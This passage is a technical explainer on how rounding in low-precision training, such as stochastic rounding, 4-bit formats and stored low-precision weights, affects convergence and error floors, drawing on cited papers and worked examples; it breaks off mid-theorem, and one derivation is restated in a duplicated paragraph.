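# Rounding error in low-precision training: its effect on convergence and on the final risk of the trained model

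## What gets rounded in training and how the error is measured

Training a machine-learning model means adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its predictions, in many small steps to fit the data. Developers long trained neural networks using 32 bits per number. Shorter formats of 16, 8 and lately 4 bits take less memory and run faster, and developers of large language models now use them for most of the multiplications in a training run. A short format can represent only a limited set of numbers, called its grid, so the computer must replace every other number with a nearby one on the grid. This replacement, called rounding or quantization, nearly always introduces an error. Over many thousands of steps, these errors can cancel, accumulate, or leave the model at a loss that further training does not improve. The outcome depends on which numbers the computer rounds, what rule it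 uses, and how large the error is relative to the noise already present in training.

Low-precision training rarely uses few bits for every number. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026), the report on a language model of that name, describes a typical mixture. The large matrix multiplications use 4-bit factors, and the weights have 16 bits. The master weights (a high-precision copy that collects the updates), the optimizer's running averages and the adding up of gradients use 32 bits. The model's developers trained it this way on about 4.5 trillion tokens (fragments of text), roughly 20% faster than in 16 bits, and then continued in 16 bits.

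### One training step and its rounding points

Linear regression is small enough to show every place where rounding can enter. Each training example has an input x, a list of d numbers, and a label y. The model predicts the label as x·w, the sum of the inputs weighted by w. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) draws a batch of B examples, measures how far the predictions miss, and moves the weights a little in the direction that reduces the miss:

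wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − (η/B) Σᵢ xᵢ (xᵢ·wₜ − yᵢ)

Here η is the learning rate and the sum runs over the batch. The forward pass computes xᵢ·wₜ, and the backward pass multiplies the prediction error by xᵢ to find which weights caused it.

Zhang, Su and Zou (2026), in *Learning under Quantization for High-Dimensional Linear Regression*, put a separate rounding operation Q at five places in this step. With a sixth for the weights that go back into memory, the step becomes

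wₜ₊₁ = Qs[ wₜ − (η/B) Σᵢ Qx(xᵢ) · Qg( Qa( Qx(xᵢ)·Qw(wₜ) ) − Qy(yᵢ) ) ]

Qw rounds the weights for use in the computation, and Qx rounds the inputs. Qa rounds their product, which in a neural network is a layer's output, or activation. Qy rounds the label, Qg rounds the prediction error that the backward pass starts from, and Qs rounds the stored weights. Dropping Qs gives training with master weights, which Zhang and colleagues treat in their main results.

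A neural network repeats this pattern in each layer. In the backward pass, each layer receives a gradient from the layer above, multiplies it by its own weights to pass the signal down, and multiplies it by its own inputs to get the change to its weights. The incoming gradient corresponds to the prediction error in the regression. *UE5M3 FP4 Block Scaling for Stable Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports a current 4-bit recipe that uses random rounding only for this incoming gradient and rounds weights and activations to the nearest grid point. The theory of Zhang and colleagues assumes a rounding rule with zero expected error at all five places, so it covers the gradient in such a recipe better than it covers the forward pass.

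Xia, Massei and colleagues (2022), in *On the influence of stochastic roundoff errors and their bias*, separate the rounding errors in a training step into those from computing the gradient, multiplying it by the learning rate, and subtracting the result from the old weights. The subtraction error scales with the weight rather than with the update. For example, in bfloat16, a 16-bit format, numbers just above 1 lie 0.0078 apart, so an update of 0.0001 to a weight there covers about one seventy-eighth of the gap. Rounding to the nearest number erases such an update every time, so training can stall when weights are stored in low precision. Ozkara, Yu and Park (2025), in *Stochastic Rounding for LLM Training*, kept the weights and the whole optimizer in bfloat16 and changed the rounding rule only at this subtraction.

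The error also depends on whether the hardware rounds the factors of a multiplication or only its result. In *Deep Learning with Limited Numerical Precision*, Gupta, Agrawal and colleagues (2015) held weights, layer outputs, backward signals and weight updates in 16 bits, but summed the products of each matrix multiplication in a wide register and rounded once at the end. A sum of a thousand products then has one rounding error instead of a thousand. Zhang and colleagues likewise assume exact arithmetic inside each matrix operation, with rounding before and after.

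### Grids and formats

A fixed-point format spaces its numbers evenly. Gupta and colleagues describe one by its count of integer bits and fractional bits. In a 16-bit format with 14 fractional bits, the quantization step Δ, the distance between neighbouring numbers, is 2^(-14), about 0.00006, and the range runs from −2 to just under 2. With 8 fractional bits, the step grows to about 0.004 and the range to ±128. A number outside the range is clipped to the nearest end. The resulting error is always toward zero and can be far larger than Δ. In a small image-recognition network that Gupta and colleagues trained, clipped layer outputs made training hard to start until they moved bits from the fraction to the integer part.

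A floating-point format spaces its numbers roughly in proportion to their size. Wang and Mahoney (2026), in *Where, When, and How Many Bits?*, write the grid as zero together with all numbers ±2^e·(1 + k·2^(-p)), where e is any integer and k runs from 0 to 2^p − 1. The p mantissa bits set the relative precision, because grid points between 2^e and 2^(e+1) lie 2^(e-p) apart. With p = 1, the positive numbers from 1 upward are 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8 and so on. Real formats also have a smallest and a largest exponent, and they space their numbers evenly near zero.

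Numerical analysts often count the leading 1 as an extra bit of precision. *Stochastic rounding* (Croci, Fasi and colleagues, 2022), for example, lists bfloat16 with 8 digits, where the convention used here gives p = 7. The last column of the table gives the largest standard deviation that random rounding can add, as a fraction of the number being rounded. It does not apply to the range near zero where representable numbers are evenly spaced.

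| Format | Bits | Mantissa bits p | Spacing just above 1 | Bound on relative error, ½·2^(-p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| binary32 | 32 | 23 | 0.00000012 | 0.000006% |
| binary16 | 16 | 10 | 0.00098 | 0.05% |
| bfloat16 | 16 | 7 | 0.0078 | 0.4% |
| E4M3 | 8 | 3 | 0.125 | 6% |
| E5M2 | 8 | 2 | 0.25 | 12.5% |
| E2M1 | 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 25% |

### Nearest and stochastic rounding

Nearest rounding maps each number to the closest grid point. Its error is at most Δ/2, where Δ is the grid spacing, and is deterministic, so the same number always gives the same error.

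Stochastic rounding picks one of the two neighbours at random. Let ℓ be the grid point below x and u the one above, so that Δ = u − ℓ. The rule goes up to u with probability q = (x − ℓ)/Δ and down to ℓ otherwise. The expected result is

(1 − q)·ℓ + q·u = ℓ + q·Δ = x,

so the rule is unbiased: its expected error is zero for every x. The variance follows in two lines. With probability (u − x)/Δ the error has size x − ℓ, and with probability (x − ℓ)/Δ it has size u − x. The expected square is therefore

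Stochastic rounding sends a number x between adjacent representable values ℓ and u to u with probability (x − ℓ)/Δ and to ℓ with probability (u − x)/Δ, where Δ = u − ℓ. The expected squared error is therefore [(u − x)(x − ℓ)² + (x − ℓ)(u − x)²]/Δ = (x − ℓ)(u − x)·[(x − ℓ) + (u − x)]/Δ = (x − ℓ)(u − x).

The variance of stochastic rounding is the distance to the grid point below times the distance to the grid point above. It is zero on the grid and largest halfway between grid points, where it equals Δ²/4 for grid spacing Δ. In floating point with p stored mantissa bits, Δ is at most 2^(-p)·|x|, so the variance is at most ¼·4^(-p)·x², and each extra mantissa bit cuts this bound by a factor of four.

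On a grid of step 1, the number 0.3 rounds up to 1 with probability 0.3 and down to 0 with probability 0.7. The expected value is 0.3 and the variance is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, below the upper bound of 0.25. With one mantissa bit, 1.2 lies between 1 and 1.5, so it rounds up with probability 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 and the variance is 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. The floating-point bound gives ¼ × ¼ × 1.44 = 0.09. On this grid, the variance relative to the square of the number is largest at 1.2, so with one mantissa bit the bound always exceeds the variance by at least 50%. This gap shrinks as the number of mantissa bits, p, grows.

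Nearest rounding always sends 0.3 to 0, with a squared error of 0.09, less than half the 0.21 expected under stochastic rounding. For numbers spread evenly between grid points, the mean squared error is Δ²/12 under nearest rounding and twice that, Δ²/6, under stochastic rounding. Stochastic rounding therefore helps only where many errors can average out. Croci and colleagues also note that it doubles the largest possible error and can reverse the order of two numbers in the same gap, since the smaller may round up and the larger down.

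Unbiased rounding preserves the expected value of a number and of sums in which the number appears once, but not of the number's product with itself. For example, 0.3 rounds to either 0 or 1, so the square of the rounded value is also 0 or 1. Its expected value is 0.3, while the true square is 0.09, and the difference of 0.21 is the variance of the rounded value. The regression step contains such a product because the input appears in both the forward and backward passes. Zhang and colleagues use one rounded copy of the input for both passes, while Wang and Mahoney round the input twice, independently, which keeps the expected gradient exact.

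### Where stochastic rounding came from and where it stands

Croci and colleagues trace stochastic rounding to a one-paragraph abstract of 1949 by George Forsythe, who proposed "random round-off" to counter the errors Harry Huskey had met when solving differential equations on the ENIAC. Xia and colleagues credit the scheme to Huskey and Douglas Hartree. According to the explainer *What is stochastic rounding* (2020), Huskey and Hartree observed that sums stop growing when each new term is too small to register, which is consistent with Forsythe having proposed the remedy. A computer of 1951 rounded at random in its multiplier, but it used a simpler rule with equal odds of rounding up or down, which is biased except halfway between grid points.

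Markus Höhfeld and Scott Fahlman brought stochastic rounding to neural networks in 1992, when they rounded weight updates at random in small networks. Gupta and colleagues applied it to deep networks in 2015. Their convolutional network for handwritten digits had a test error of 0.77% in 32-bit arithmetic. In 16-bit arithmetic with stochastic rounding, the error was 0.83% with 14 fractional bits for the weights and 0.90% with 12. Training in 16 bits with nearest rounding failed to converge.

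*What is New in Stochastic Rounding* (El Arar, Fasi and colleagues, 2026) surveys developments since 2022. Much of the survey concerns the gap between the exact rule and what hardware can do. The rule needs an exact probability, but a chip draws only r random bits, so it can produce only multiples of 2^(-r). With three bits and simple truncation, 0.3 rounds up to 1 with probability 2/8, so its expected value is 0.25 and the rounding is slightly biased. For a sum of n terms, El Arar and colleagues suggest about ½·log₂ n random bits, or ten for a million terms. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips use up to 16 when they convert from 32 bits to 8, and AMD's MI300 uses 20 or 21, so the bias there is tiny. A draft standard for machine-learning arithmetic, IEEE P3109, specifies three variants of the rule without fixing the number of bits. Several companies have proposed taking the "random" bits from the data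 itself, which removes the need for a random number generator but leaves open how random the errors are.

In 4-bit training of language models, stochastic rounding is now used mainly for the gradients. El Arar and colleagues report that nearest rounding, which has smaller individual errors, works better in the forward pass, and that stochastic rounding there hinders convergence. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) compares 4-bit recipes on models of 8 and 30 billion parameters over as many as a trillion tokens. It proposes a recipe that also estimates gradients without bias, but with less error than stochastic rounding.

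### Additive and multiplicative error

The product of two distances is exact but hard to work with, since it depends on where each number falls between its neighbours. Zhang and colleagues use two idealizations instead. Write e = Q(x) − x for the error of a rounded vector x. The error is additive with strength ε if E[e eᵀ | x] = ε·I, which means that every coordinate's error has variance ε, whatever the coordinate's size, and errors of different coordinates are uncorrelated. It is multiplicative with strength ε if E[e eᵀ | x] = ε·x xᵀ, so the variance of each coordinate's error is ε times the square of that coordinate. Additive error models integer and fixed-point formats, and multiplicative error models floating point. The strength ε is roughly 4^(-b) for a b-bit integer format with a fixed range, and roughly 4^(-p) for a floating-point format with p mantissa bits.

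Real stochastic rounding does not in general follow either idealized model, as Wang and Mahoney note. On an evenly spaced grid, the variance of the rounding error varies between 0 and Δ²/4 and is constant only on average. The multiplicative definition requires the error to stretch or shrink the whole vector by a single random factor, because the matrix x xᵀ has rank one. Hardware usually rounds each coordinate separately, so the errors of different coordinates are uncorrelated.

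For a Gaussian number with mean zero and variance g, Wang and Mahoney prove that the rounding variance, averaged over the number's distribution, lies between 4^(-p)·g/192 and 4^(-p)·g/4. These bounds justify treating the variance of floating-point error as proportional to 4^(-p) and to the square of the number's typical size. They differ by a factor of 48, so they are too loose to predict a loss to the second decimal.

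Four-bit formats mix the two kinds of error. The non-negative numbers in E2M1 are 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. The spacing is a constant 0.5 up to 2, as in an integer format, and grows above 2. NVFP4, the 4-bit format in the training recipes above, adds a common scale for each group of 16 numbers. If that scale maps the largest magnitude in a group to 6, every number less than a third as large has additive error. A single large value therefore widens the spacing for the other 15 numbers in its group.

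### Risk, and the noise that is there without rounding

An error in a weight or a gradient matters only through its effect on the finished model. The usual measure is the population risk, the expected loss on new data, which for linear regression is L(w) = ½·E[(y − x·w)²]. Even the best weights w* have some risk if the labels are noisy, so theory looks at the excess risk L(w) − L(w*). For squared loss this has a closed form,

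L(w) − L(w*) = ½·(w − w*)ᵀ H (w − w*),

where H = E[x xᵀ] is the data covariance, the matrix of second moments of the inputs. Its eigenvalues say how much the data vary in each direction. A given error in the weights is expensive along a direction with a large eigenvalue and nearly free along one with a small eigenvalue, which is why the spectrum of H, the list of its eigenvalues, enters most of the results on rounding.

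Wang and Mahoney use a slightly different baseline. They train only the weights on M < d features, each a fixed random combination of the d inputs. They measure excess risk relative to the label noise σ²/2, so it includes the error that remains because the model is too small to represent the target. The effect of rounding on risk is then the risk of the rounded run minus the risk of an exact run with the same learning rate, batch size and number of steps T.

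The measured error also depends on which weights training outputs and on whether predictions at test time use rounding. The output can be the last iterate, meaning the weights after the final step, or the averaged weights, meaning their mean over the run. Wang and Mahoney trained a small image classifier with one-bit rounding of its activations and measured a test loss of 1.624 with exact predictions and 1.672 with rounded ones. Theoretical results normally refer to exact predictions.

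SGD is noisy even in perfect arithmetic, because each batch is a random sample. A single weight shows how much noise stays. Let h be the mean square of the input, σ² the variance of the label noise, and V the variance of the weight around its best value. Each step shrinks the distance to the best value by a factor 1 − ηh, and the labels in the batch add a random kick of variance η²hσ²/B. (The randomness of the inputs adds a little more, ignored here.) The two effects balance when

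V = (1 − ηh)²·V + η²hσ²/B, which gives V ≈ ησ²/(2B) for small ηh.

The excess risk settles at an error floor of ½hV ≈ ηhσ²/(4B), however long training continues. Halving the learning rate or doubling the batch size halves this floor.

Wang and Mahoney give the full version for data whose j-th eigenvalue falls like j^(-a), with a second exponent b, between 1 and a, for how fast the target's dependence on successive inputs fades. Write τ = ηT for the total learning rate spent. Up to constant factors, and for τ up to M^a, exact SGD has the risk

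- last iterate: M^(1-b) + τ^(-(b-1)/a) + (η/B)·(σ² + M^(1-b))
- averaged weights: M^(1-b) + τ^(-(b-1)/a) + (η/B)·(σ² + M^(1-b))·τ^(-(a-1)/a)

The first term is the error from using a small model, the second is the error from stopping early, and the third is the batch noise. In the last iterate, as in the one-weight calculation, the batch noise does not shrink with training time. Averaging the weights multiplies it by a factor that does. For a = 2 and b = 1.5, which Wang and Mahoney use in their simulations, that factor is 1/√τ, or one hundredth at τ = 10,000. The same rounding error can therefore be negligible relative to the batch noise in the last iterate but noticeable in the averaged weights, unless averaging shrinks the rounding error just as fast.

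## Weights stored in low precision: stalling and the error floor

An error in a gradient or an activation affects one update. An error in a stored weight stays, because the next step starts from the rounded value. Training without a high-precision copy repeats the update

w ← Q(w − ηg),

where g is the gradient from the current batch. Every weight sits on a grid point at every step, and its next move depends on how the update ηg compares with the grid spacing Δ.

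### Stalling

On an evenly spaced grid with spacing Δ, nearest rounding leaves the weight unchanged whenever η|g| is below Δ/2. Stochastic rounding moves it by a full Δ with probability η|g|/Δ, as long as η|g| is below Δ, so the expected move equals the intended one. With Δ = 1/64 (about 0.0156), a learning rate η of 0.001 and a gradient g of 1, the update covers 6.4% of the gap to the next grid point. Stochastic rounding then leaves the weight unchanged about 15 times out of 16 and otherwise moves it by about 16 times the intended update.

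A lower learning rate makes stalling worse. For the loss f(w) = w²/2, whose exact gradient is w, nearest rounding freezes the weight anywhere within Δ/(2η) of the minimum. With Δ = 1/64, that distance is 0.78 at a learning rate of 0.01 and 7.8 at 0.001. Batch noise can still move a frozen weight if it pushes the gradient's magnitude above Δ/(2η). If the noise has standard deviation 1, this happens to a weight near the minimum in 43% of steps at the higher learning rate, but in fewer than one step in 100 trillion at the lower one.

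In floating point, the smallest update that is not rounded away grows with the size of the weight. Xia and colleagues minimized (x − 1024)² by gradient descent in an 8-bit format with two mantissa bits. The format represents 1024 exactly, yet under nearest rounding the iterate stopped changing from the eighth step on, short of the minimum. Between 512 and 1024 the format's numbers are 128 apart, so nearest rounding erases any update smaller than 64 in that range. In a model with many weights, some can stall while others keep changing.

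### The floor under stochastic rounding

Stochastic rounding prevents stalling, but it adds noise at every step. The two neighbouring grid points lie η|g| and Δ − η|g| away, so the variance is η|g|·(Δ − η|g|), which is at most Δ·η|g|. Li, De and colleagues (2017), in *Training Quantized Nets*, add this up over all d weights. The expected squared error of one step is at most Δ·η·‖g‖₁, where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, and therefore at most

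√d·Δ·η·G,

where G bounds the root-mean-square length of the gradient. The variance from batch noise shrinks with the square of the learning rate. The variance from rounding shrinks only in proportion to it, and the floor follows from that difference.

The proof tracks the squared distance to the best weights w*. Each step reduces it by at least 2η times the current excess loss. The same step adds at most η²G² from the gradient and √d·Δ·η·G from rounding. The cross term between the rounding error and the rest averages to zero because the rounding is unbiased. Dividing everything by 2η leaves ηG²/2 from the gradient and √d·Δ·G/2 from rounding, and the learning rate has dropped out of the second. For a loss F with curvature at least μ in every direction and a learning rate of 1/(μ(t+1)) at step t, Li and colleagues obtain

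E[F(w̄)] − F(w*) ≤ (1 + log(T+1))·G²/(2μT) + √d·Δ·G/2,

where w̄ is the average of the weights over the run. The first term goes to zero with more steps and the second does not. They prove the same floor for losses that are merely convex, with a learning rate falling as 1/√t. Although the bound concerns averaged weights, the proof gives no credit for rounding errors that cancel in the average. It averages the losses along the run and then uses convexity, which guarantees that the averaged weights do no worse.

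With a billion weights, a grid spacing of 2^(-14) and G = 1, the factor √d raises the floor to 0.97, which would make the guarantee useless for most purposes. The factor enters only in the last step of the calculation, where √d·G replaces the sum of absolute gradient entries. That replacement is tight when the gradient is spread evenly over all weights. If only k entries are nonzero, √k takes the place of √d. Zheng Li and Christopher De Sa later developed this idea in *Dimension-Free Bounds for Low-Precision Training*. Even when a bound doesn't contain d, the floor still grows with the number of weights if every weight has its own gradient noise, because the sum of absolute entries grows too.

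### One weight, worked through

The bound is an upper limit, and a proof can be wasteful. A single weight with loss f(w) = w²/2 shows what the floor actually is. Let the measured gradient be g = w + σu, where u is a standard normal random number, and let the updates be small enough that η|g| almost never exceeds Δ. The weight then either stays or jumps by Δ against the sign of g, with probability η|g|/Δ. The expected square after the step is

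w² − 2wΔ·sign(g)·(η|g|/Δ) + Δ²·(η|g|/Δ) = w² − 2ηwg + ηΔ|g|.

Once the process has settled, the last two terms must cancel on average. Since E[wg] = E[w²], this gives

E[w²] = Δ·E|g|/2.

The learning rate appears in both terms and cancels. Near the minimum the gradient is almost pure noise, so E|g| is about √(2/π)·σ, or 0.8σ, and E[w²] is about 0.4σΔ. With σ = 1 and Δ = 1/64, E[w²] is 0.0062 and the typical error is 0.079, or five grid steps. The weight is usually several steps away from the minimum, w = 0, even though the minimum is itself a grid point.

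The squared error is about a hundred times Δ²/4, the largest variance of a single rounding. The pull toward the minimum is weak at a small learning rate, so the errors of many steps accumulate before it removes them. Exact SGD with a learning rate of 0.001 would settle at a squared error of about 0.0005, one twelfth of the rounded run's. The rounded weight has an excess loss of 0.0031. The bound of Li and colleagues gives 0.0078, which is 2.5 times the actual excess here, but its dependence on Δ and on the size of the gradient is correct.

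Raising the learning rate does not help either. Once ησ exceeds Δ, batch noise alone contributes ησ²/2, which is more than σΔ/2. *SWALP* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) proves for the same one-weight problem that there is a constant A > 0 such that, for every learning rate, the long-run value of E[w²] is at least A·σΔ. The proof shows that, wherever the weight sits, the rounding variance per step is at least a constant times the smaller of Δ² and ησΔ, then solves the balance equation for both cases and finds a multiple of σΔ in each. The proof gives no numerical value for A, so the 0.4 comes from the small-step balance. The theorem does show that the floor is proportional to Δ, and that no better analysis of plain SGD with stored low-precision weights can improve the Δ to Δ².

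One more fractional bit halves Δ and cuts the largest variance of a single rounding to a quarter, but it only halves the floor. Yang and colleagues also trained a logistic regression on the MNIST handwritten digits for 3 million steps, keeping two integer bits in the weights and varying the number of fractional bits. Plain SGD had a test error of 7.84% in 32-bit floating point and 8.06% with ten fractional bits. The error rose to 8.76% with six, 12.16% with four and 15.91% with two.

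The formula also shows that the floor comes from the grid and the batch noise together, and that reducing either one lowers it. If σ is zero, the weight moves to the grid point 0 and stays there. A batch of B examples divides σ by √B, so it lowers E[w²] by a factor of √B, whereas in exact SGD it lowers the corresponding floor by a factor of B.

### Why a smaller learning rate does not help

In exact SGD, a lower learning rate lowers the error floor. Li and colleagues showed that SGD with stochastic rounding of stored weights lacks this property, even for non-convex losses.

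They model the weights as a Markov chain, a random process whose next state depends only on its current state, with the grid points as states. For a small learning rate η, a weight jumps up with probability proportional to η times the average upward push, and down with probability proportional to η times the average downward push. The probability that two weights jump in the same step is of order η², which is negligible in the limit of small η. The chance of leaving a state therefore falls with η, but when a weight does move, the odds of up against down do not depend on η. With a learning rate ten times smaller, the chain moves between states with the same odds but takes ten times as long.

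In the one-weight example, when the weight is 0.079 from the minimum, only about 55% of its jumps go toward the minimum, whatever the learning rate.

Li and colleagues prove that as the learning rate η goes to zero, the long-run distribution over grid points converges to a fixed limit that gives every grid point a positive probability. The proof assumes that very large gradients are rare and that, at every grid point, the noise sometimes pushes each weight in either direction. They also prove that the time needed to approach the long-run distribution grows without bound as η goes to zero. Below some learning rate, reducing η further therefore slows training without improving the result.

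They illustrated this on a loss curve with three valleys, with minima at 0, 2.5 and 4.75 and losses there of 2, 0.75 and 0.19. Training started at 4.0, inside the deepest valley, on a grid of step 0.5, and ran for a million steps at learning rates from 1 down to 0.001. With BinaryConnect, which rounds the weights only to compute gradients and accumulates the updates in high precision, the rounded weight visited a wide range of values at high learning rates and concentrated near the best minimum at low ones. With stochastic rounding of the stored weight, the distribution of the weight narrowed slightly as the learning rate fell, then stayed broad.

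Sometimes a smaller step makes the result worse. Zhang, Wilson and De Sa (2022), in *Low-Precision Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, studied a method that adds random noise of variance 2η to each update to sample from a distribution over weights instead of finding one best setting. This noise has a typical size of √(2η), which at small η is far larger than the gradient step, so rounding adds variance much faster than the gradient removes it. For a standard normal target on a grid of step 1/8, the same balance as before gives a variance of about 2.2 at η = 0.001 and 7 at η = 0.0001, where the correct value is 1. In their experiment on this target, the samples also spread further from the correct distribution as the step shrank. They fixed the method with a rounding rule that counts the rounding variance as part of the noise the sampler has to add.

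### Neural networks

Li and colleagues tested the most extreme case, image classifiers whose convolutional weights take only two values. All runs used Adam, an optimizer that scales each weight's step by its recent gradients. The table gives the percentage of test images that three of the networks misclassified.

| Weights in training | ResNet-56, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-56, CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18, ImageNet |
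|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 8.10 | 33.98 | 36.04 |
| One bit, with high-precision copy | 8.83 | 35.34 | 52.11 |
| One bit, stochastic rounding, large batch | 19.84 | 50.79 | 77.68 |
| One bit, stochastic rounding | 26.49 | 58.06 | 88.86 |
| One bit, nearest rounding | 33.56 | 68.39 | 91.07 |

The ordering matches the theory's prediction, as does the gain from larger batches. Li and colleagues tried batches of 128 to 1,024 images and found that stochastic rounding improved with each increase, while the method that keeps a high-precision copy of the weights did best with small batches.

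They also counted how many weights had changed sign since the start of training in another network, VGG-BC. Under nearest rounding no convolutional weight ever changed, so those layers stalled completely. Under stochastic rounding nearly 40% ended with a different sign, close to the 50% that random reassignment would give. With a high-precision copy of the weights, the share never passed 20%. The network's error on CIFAR-10 was 21.88% under nearest rounding, where the unrounded layers could still learn on top of the frozen random filters. Stochastic rounding lowered it only to 20.56%.

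The loss of accuracy is worse with one-bit weights, which have the coarsest possible grid, and closer to tolerable with 8-bit weights. Zhang, Wilson and De Sa trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in 8-bit block floating point, a format in which a group of numbers shares one exponent. SGD had a test error of 5.86% when the weights were stored only in 8 bits, with stochastic rounding, against 4.75% with a high-precision copy of the weights and 4.71% in 32-bit training. On CIFAR-100 the three figures were 26.19%, 22.9% and 22.64%. Nearly all the loss of accuracy came from storing the weights in 8 bits, since the run with a high-precision copy used the same 8-bit format for everything else. They report that nearest rounding generally does much worse than stochastic rounding, especially on deep networks. On ImageNet they could not get reasonable results with stored 8-bit weights, and suggest that the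 choice of hyperparameters may be the cause.

### Rounding with a deliberate bias

Under stochastic rounding most small updates are still rounded away, and the weight moves only in rare jumps. Xia and colleagues proposed a biased, signed rule that makes the jumps more frequent. It adds a fixed amount ε to the probability of rounding in the direction opposite to the gradient, with the total capped at one. When updates are smaller than half the gap Δ, the expected move rises from η|g| to η|g| + εΔ. With Δ = 1/64, an update of 0.001 and ε = 0.1, the weight moves 2.6 times as fast on average. In floating point Δ grows with the weight, so the added term εΔ is largest for large weights.

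The signed rule sped up convergence in experiments. On a quadratic problem with 1,000 variables in bfloat16, gradient descent with nearest rounding stalled at the first step. After 4,000 steps, the relative error in the solution was 1.50 with stochastic rounding and 0.12 with the signed rule at ε = 0.4. The signed rule also converged faster than 32-bit arithmetic. For logistic regression on MNIST in an 8-bit format, the signed rule with ε = 0.1 needed 82 passes over the data to reach the test error that 32-bit training reached in 150. A larger ε made the iterates overshoot the optimum.

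Much of this gain amounts to a larger step, so comparisons at a fixed learning rate overstate the advantage of the biased rule. Biased rounding can also raise the error floor when gradients are noisy, a case not covered by Xia and colleagues' analysis of gradient descent without batch noise. In the one-weight example with noise, the jump probability becomes η|g|/Δ + ε, and many of the extra jumps follow the sign of a gradient that is mostly noise. When ε dominates, the balance gives E[w²] ≈ 0.63σΔ, more than 50% higher than the 0.4σΔ of unbiased rounding. Biased rounding therefore suits the early part of a run, where the gradient has a clear sign, better than the end.

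### Shrinking the noise and the grid

The error floor is a product of batch noise and grid spacing, so a method that drives both to zero should have no floor. In *High-Accuracy Low-Precision Training*, De Sa, Leszczynski and colleagues (2018) built such a method in two stages.

The first stage removes the batch noise with an existing technique, stochastic variance-reduced gradient (SVRG). At intervals the algorithm stores a reference point w̃ and computes the gradient there over the whole training set. For each sampled example i it then uses the gradient

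∇fᵢ(w) − ∇fᵢ(w̃) + ∇F(w̃),

where fᵢ is the loss on that example and F the loss on the whole set. Its expected value is still the true gradient. The first two terms nearly cancel when w is near w̃, so the noise fades as both approach the optimum. With weights stored on a fixed grid and stochastic rounding, the excess loss then shrinks by a constant factor γ per round, down to a floor of

2dΔ²λ/(γ(1 − γ)),

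where λ bounds the curvature of the loss on any example. The floor scales with Δ² where plain SGD has Δ. This fits the one-weight result: the floor there is σΔ, and near the optimum σ has itself shrunk to the order of Δ.

The second stage shrinks the grid, and De Sa and colleagues call the full algorithm HALP. It writes the weights as w̃ + z, keeps w̃ in high precision and stores only the offset z in b bits. If the curvature is at least μ in every direction, the optimum lies within ‖∇F(w̃)‖/μ of w̃. HALP therefore resets the spacing at each round to

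Δ = ‖∇F(w̃)‖ / (μ·(2^(b−1) − 1)),

which just covers that distance. As the gradient falls, the same b bits describe an ever smaller region ever more finely.

De Sa and colleagues prove that HALP reaches any accuracy at a fixed bit width, provided that

b > 1 + log₂(1 + √(2κ²d(1 + γ))/γ),

where κ = λ/μ is the condition number, the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature. For 100 weights, κ = 10 and γ = ½, the condition calls for 10 bits. Raising κ to 100 calls for 13. A badly conditioned problem thus needs more bits, because its small gradients say little about how far away the optimum is.

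On a synthetic linear regression with 100 features, 8-bit HALP followed 64-bit SVRG and ended at a more accurate solution, because close to the optimum the 64-bit numbers had a larger rounding error than the rescaled 8-bit offsets. Results on neural networks, where the theorem does not apply, were mixed. In a simulation of 8-bit weight updates on CIFAR-10, HALP matched the validation accuracy of full-precision SVRG. On a small character-level language model, it nearly matched the training loss of full-precision SVRG but predicted validation text less well than 8-bit SVRG on a fixed grid.

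Each round of HALP needs a gradient over the full training set, so the computation per round grows with the size of the dataset. This is practical for a regression with a thousand examples but not for a language model trained on most of its text only once. HALP also needs a value for μ, which is not given for a neural network and which De Sa and colleagues chose by grid search. To get below the error floor, HALP relies on a reference point w̃, which it updates rarely but always stores in high precision.

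## When rounding errors cancel: weight averaging and high-precision copies

Averaging the weights also removes or lowers the error floor, with far less overhead than HALP. Under stochastic rounding, a stored weight fluctuates around its best value, so its mean over many steps can be much more accurate than its value at any one step. The mean can also lie between grid points. For example, a weight that is 0 for three steps and 1 for one step has a mean of ¼, which is not on the integer grid.

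### Adding up the updates

Suppose the loss is quadratic, ½·(w − w*)ᵀH(w − w*), like the excess risk of linear regression. With stored low-precision weights, one step of SGD is

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − ηH(wₜ − w*) − ηnₜ + rₜ,

where nₜ is the batch noise in the gradient and rₜ is the rounding error. Adding this equation over T steps cancels every intermediate weight except in the gradient term. Dividing by ηT then gives

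H(w̄ − w*) = (w₀ − w_T)/(ηT) − n̄ + r̄/η,

where w̄, n̄ and r̄ are the means over the T steps. The averaged weights appear on the left because the gradient of a quadratic is linear, so the mean of the gradients equals the gradient at the mean weight.

Every term on the right goes to zero as T grows. The first comes from the starting point, and its square falls as 1/T². The other two are averages of errors that have mean zero given the earlier steps, so errors from different steps are uncorrelated and the variance of their average is 1/T of the variance of a single error. The squared distance between w̄ and w* therefore falls as 1/T, with no floor. The grid spacing Δ affects how many steps a given accuracy takes, but not the point the average converges to.

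The single weight from the stalling calculation, with curvature 1, noise σ = 1, Δ = 1/64 and η = 0.001, reaches a steady mean squared error of 0.0062. The average of the weight over T steps has a squared error of about 0.8σΔ/(ηT), or 12.5/T, once the starting point no longer matters. After a million steps its typical error is 0.0035, less than a quarter of a grid step. Averaged SGD in exact arithmetic has a squared error of 1/T, so the run with rounding needs 12.5 times as many steps to reach the same accuracy.

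Rounding adds more steps when the learning rate is smaller. In exact SGD the learning rate cancels, because each step multiplies the batch noise by η and the formula for w̄ divides by η. The step does not multiply the rounding error by η. Cutting η tenfold cuts the variance of each rounding only about tenfold, but the formula divides that variance by η², which is a hundred times smaller, so the run needs ten times as many steps. In the example, rounding adds less than 1% to the number of steps at η = 0.1, adds about 40% at η = 0.01, and multiplies the number by 125 at η = 0.0001.

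The same slowdown makes errors in a weight last longer. A displaced weight needs about 1/(ηh) steps to recover, where h is the curvature, so positions fewer steps apart than that are nearly the same. A million steps at η = 0.001 contain only about 500 independent positions.

### The theorem for quadratic losses

Yang and colleagues built their method, SWALP, on this effect. It runs low-precision SGD with stochastic rounding, and after a warm-up it adds the current weights to a running average from time to time. Only the average has higher precision. For a quadratic loss with curvature at least μ in every direction, a learning rate below one over the largest curvature, total gradient noise of variance at most σ², and averaging at every step, they prove

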